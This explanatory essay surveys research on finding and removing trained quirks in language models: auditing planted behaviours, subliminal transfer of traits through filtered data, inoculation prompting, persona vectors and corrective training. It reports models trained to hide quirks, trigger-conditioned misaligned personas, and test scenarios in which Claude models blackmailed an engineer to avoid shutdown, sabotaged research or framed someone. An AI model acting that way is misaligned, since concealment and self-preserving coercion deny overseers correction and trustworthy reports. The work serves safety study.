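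They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the models they had trained directly. The rate was only 10.8% when the quirk had entered through the preference data of the model's normal training, and 16.3% when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

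OpenAI attributes the goblins to a reward used in ordinary training and the later reuse of the model's answers, so its account resembles both of these harder cases. An auditor who did well on AuditBench might therefore do much worse with a real quirk. However, the harder cases used models with about a billion parameters, and the result may differ in larger ones.

It isn't clear why the more realistic quirks were harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of typical planting data leaves a trace of its own, which would make less realistic quirks easier to read. Dilution of the quirk's traces by ordinary training data doesn't seem to explain the difference, although *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, describes it as a known difficulty. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated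 data, the oracle's accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four.

Their best results also required a copy of the model from before the quirk. A commercial developer has earlier versions, but those may already have the quirk, as OpenAI suspects happened with the goblins. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar limit. Their adapter made models report a planted behaviour in 22–26% of answers when the behaviour was newer than the adapter, but in only 8–10% when it was older.

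In another respect, planted quirks may be harder to find, because researchers trained these models to hide them. Nobody trained ChatGPT to deny that it liked goblins. But the lack of training to hide quirks may help auditors less than expected. Before that training, the AuditBench models that had learned from example conversations admitted their behaviour in only about 9% of answers. Real models also learn most of their habits from examples and rewards, so asking them about their quirks is unlikely to produce a complete list.

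Real quirks can also be much rarer than planted ones. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, an auditor who reads 50 has only a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice, the minimum needed to suspect a habit. The AuditBench researchers, by contrast, confirmed that each of their models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did in situations where it was meant to appear.

Reading activations helped researchers investigate an unplanned quirk in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, and the descriptions of the activations kept mentioning the eventual language long before the model switched to it. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect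 faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

Activations helped to find the cause of the quirk, but the quirk was obvious in the output, so this case doesn't show that activations would reveal a habit nobody had noticed. Outsiders studying Claude's use of "load-bearing" have made little progress in finding its cause.

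Developers could also test auditors on real quirks. OpenAI, for example, could give them the version of GPT-5.4 with the goblins, or the version of GPT-4o it withdrew, alongside models with planted habits that appear about as often. The auditors would have to be people who hadn't heard about the real quirks, or AI models trained before they were reported. Comparing the two success rates would show how much tests with planted quirks overstate or understate how well auditors find quirks in deployed models.

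## Experiments on how trained traits spread and how far corrections reach

After tracing the goblin mentions to a reward signal, OpenAI removed training data that contained creature words. This filtering works if the habit spreads through those words, but experiments since 2025 show that a model can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

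Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

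*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and a very strict filter. The teacher had to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the remaining answers without showing it the teacher's instruction. Some students still acquired the teacher's favourite animal.

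Ordinary sentences can have the same effect. Gisler and colleagues had animal-loving teacher models paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the results chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the owl effect was not statistically significant.

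The researchers then gave the dolphin-loving teacher insulting sentences to paraphrase, such as a claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". Its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, though a reader checking the paraphrases for affection toward dolphins would have found almost none.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. In simplified form, suppose both begin with the same weights and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ describe how the model's raw scores for some input change as its weights change. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's scores on that input, its weights move by

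$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$d\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

which can't be negative, whatever the input is. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no further away. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

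This argument gives the direction in which the student will change, but not how much it will change or which numbers matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings about where the signal is. Much of it comes from the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and excluding those positions from training mostly stops the transfer. Tokens can also become linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely.

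In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) averaged the teacher model's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to a model's activations can produce the trait without an instruction. When the team removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

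The vector also helped predict which preferences would spread. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to one model never made it favour the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference either.

### How much the shared starting point matters

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must begin with the same weights for a trait to spread. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a preference can spread between models that began with different weights, though usually much more weakly. They used small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The last column of the table covers only the students that chose their teacher's preferred animal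 more often than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
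| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successful students than chance would produce. But the medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller than the medians in the table. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

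Traits spread between different models more consistently with another method, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token. A preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this method. Deleting words from the text doesn't fully prevent the transfer, because the teacher can assign a high probability to "bear" where the text contains another word. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

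Subliminal learning can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. "Wolf" appeared in 97.9% of the student's answers about favourite animals with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with a prompt that called it Qwen, its real name. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it is a fragile by-product of training small adapters. That can't be true of every model, because Tang and colleagues found the effect in a Pythia model with all its weights trained.

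When a developer tries to remove a quirk, the model that wrote the training data therefore matters as well as the words the data contain. If OpenAI deletes every answer that mentions a goblin but keeps the same model's other answers, a successor with the same starting weights could still pick up some of the preference. Nobody has shown that this happened with goblins. A favourite animal is also a simpler trait than a habit of putting creatures into metaphors, and a successor would probably learn that habit much more from answers that mention goblins than from answers that don't.

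It would be safer for a model without the habit to write the training data. Where that isn't possible, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detected and prevented the transfer of habits through data that had already passed a keyword filter and a check by a model. A developer should also test the new model for related habits, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), models trained on a teacher model's data sometimes picked up a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's actual trait.

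### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Filtering training data can't remove one habit and keep another when both appear in every example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

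The same method worked against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues paired the training examples with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the wider harm almost disappeared for three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

They suggest that the instruction works because it makes the trait less surprising, so training has to change the model less. The mathematics of fine-tuning supports this. If the model gives the next token in an example the probability $p$, training pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to

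$$1-p$$

Suppose the model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth. (These percentages are invented.)

Two of their experiments fit this explanation. In one, an instruction that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the bad behaviour gave no protection. In the other, they first taught a model to write in capitals when its name was Alice and in Spanish when its name was Bob. Telling the model its name then worked as an inoculation, which it had not done before. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also cites earlier work by Wichers and colleagues, in which instructions that brought out the trait more strongly gave better protection.

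The trait may remain in the model, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used training data that made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Adolf Hitler in 31% of answers when a question had a certain format. They inoculated ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. The results varied widely between copies. With a different inoculating instruction, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

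Developers may be able to identify in advance which prompts will revive a behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that did so most strongly also produced activations closest to those of the inoculating instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), using that instruction with only some of the training examples and varied ordinary prompts with the rest reduced leakage on average, though the benefit of varying the prompts was uncertain in one of the tests.

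### Why the Nerdy prompt didn't contain the goblins

In these experiments, a trait trained under one instruction appeared mostly under that instruction. OpenAI rewarded playful answers only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it.

The prompt's wording may explain part of the difference. The Nerdy prompt was an instruction to be playful and never mentioned goblins, so it resembled the instruction that gave no protection in Tan and colleagues' experiment. An inoculation prompt would have been something like "You mention goblins whenever you can".

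OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, where a prompt that encourages a habit can have the opposite effect on training. If an answer mentions a goblin with probability $p$ and goblins earn an extra reward of $\Delta R$, the average push towards goblins is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta R$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model can be rewarded only for goblins it writes. Suppose the Nerdy prompt raised $p$ from 0.1% to 10%. The push would fall by about a tenth in fine-tuning on fixed examples, but would become 90 times as strong in reinforcement learning. It becomes small again only when a prompt makes the habit appear almost every time.

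This can't be the whole explanation because, as Dubiński and colleagues note, Anthropic researchers found that inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. The researchers told the model it was allowed to cheat on programming tasks. This may have made cheating compatible with being a well-behaved assistant, so that rewarding it didn't encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. Mentioning goblins doesn't suggest that an assistant is badly behaved, so permitting it wouldn't help in the same way.

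Inoculation also requires the instruction to stay attached to the examples. Any such protection would have ended if OpenAI reused the rewarded answers in later fine-tuning without their Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with small models supports the idea that a trait can spread this way.

The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem. OpenAI measured a relative increase, which can be large even for a rare habit. The inoculation experiments measured the share of answers with a trait, often in fewer than 1,000 answers per model, so they could easily have missed a rise like the one OpenAI saw outside the Nerdy prompt.

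OpenAI could compare these explanations by training two copies of a model with the Nerdy reward, one under the original prompt and one under a version that also asks for goblins. If the second copy mentioned goblins less often in ordinary conversations, the lack of such a request in the original prompt would be an important reason the habit spread. If it mentioned them more often, the effect of rewarding extra goblins during training would have outweighed any protection from asking for them.

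### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Software can find one from a plain description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

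To monitor a model, a developer measures how far an activation $h$ points in this direction:

$$s(h)=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If the average of $s$ on the same prompts rises from one version to the next, training may have strengthened the trait. Blank and colleagues tracked a student in a similar way as it trained on the teacher's numbers. Its activations moved steadily in the direction of the teacher's vector, while those of a student trained on neutral data hardly did.

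To steer the model, the developer changes the activations while it writes:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Like a system prompt, this method leaves the weights unchanged, but it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Steering has side effects because it applies the same change whether or not the trait is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattering answers have a score $s$ of 5 and neutral ones a score of 1. Subtracting 4 makes the flattering answers neutral but pushes the neutral ones to −3, where the model may behave oddly. Anthropic found that suppressing a trait in a finished model made it less capable in general. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards did less damage. This works much like inoculation, because the vector already supplies the trait, so training has to change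 the weights less.

A more careful method changes only what fine-tuning added. If $h_0$ is the activation of the original model on the same text and $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, the developer can use

$$h'=h-\big((h-h_0)\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v$$

Blank and colleagues did this with students that had acquired a favourite animal, and it removed more than half of the preference. The method barely changes neutral answers if fine-tuning didn't move them along the vector. But the developer has to run two models. The remaining preference also shows that a single direction doesn't always contain a whole trait.

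Persona vectors are better suited to sycophancy than to a quirk like mentioning goblins. Someone has to describe a trait before its vector can be extracted, so the method can't reveal a habit that nobody has noticed. And if the vector for mentioning goblins overlaps with the one for playfulness, suppressing the goblins would also remove some of the style that users wanted when they chose the Nerdy personality.

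### Training on the test and training on advice

A developer who retrains a model also needs to know whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved in these scenarios.

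| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have about the same score, but the models behaved differently in separate automated audits. Training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in those audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result, although its training data were much less like the test. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two corrections equally good.

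Anthropic saw a similar difference in released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

The gain depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, training on advice about the same subject gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers helped because they explained why one action was better than another, but say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

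Training on good answers reduced misbehaviour more when the researchers paired those answers with an instruction to be ruthless, which looks like inoculation in reverse. The instruction made a good answer less likely before training, so under the formula for fine-tuning, each example would have changed the model more.

These methods are also relevant to the theory that Claude learned the word "genuinely" from its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trains models on documents about the constitution and on answers rewritten to match it. But Anthropic has used these methods in released models only since Opus 4.5, and users had already noticed the word in Sonnet 4.5, which came out earlier.

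Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the problem is narrow. A fondness for goblins may be narrow enough, but sycophancy is too broad, because a model can learn to stop praising bad business plans and still agree with a user's mistaken medical beliefs.

Even a narrow problem can survive in contexts that the correction didn't cover. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful. In another test, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Harmful answers almost disappeared from ordinary conversations, but when a prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was about ten times as high,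 though still low at 0.41%.

Lindsey (2026) reports the same difficulty at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, and Lindsey doesn't say how often it happens, but it agrees with the results for training on test-like scenarios. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less about what a correction has changed.

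To check whether a correction for goblins worked, a developer would have to count mentions of them again in code reviews, in long agent runs and under a prompt like Nerdy's. The test under the Nerdy-like prompt matters most, because a habit is most likely to return under prompts that resemble the ones used to train it.
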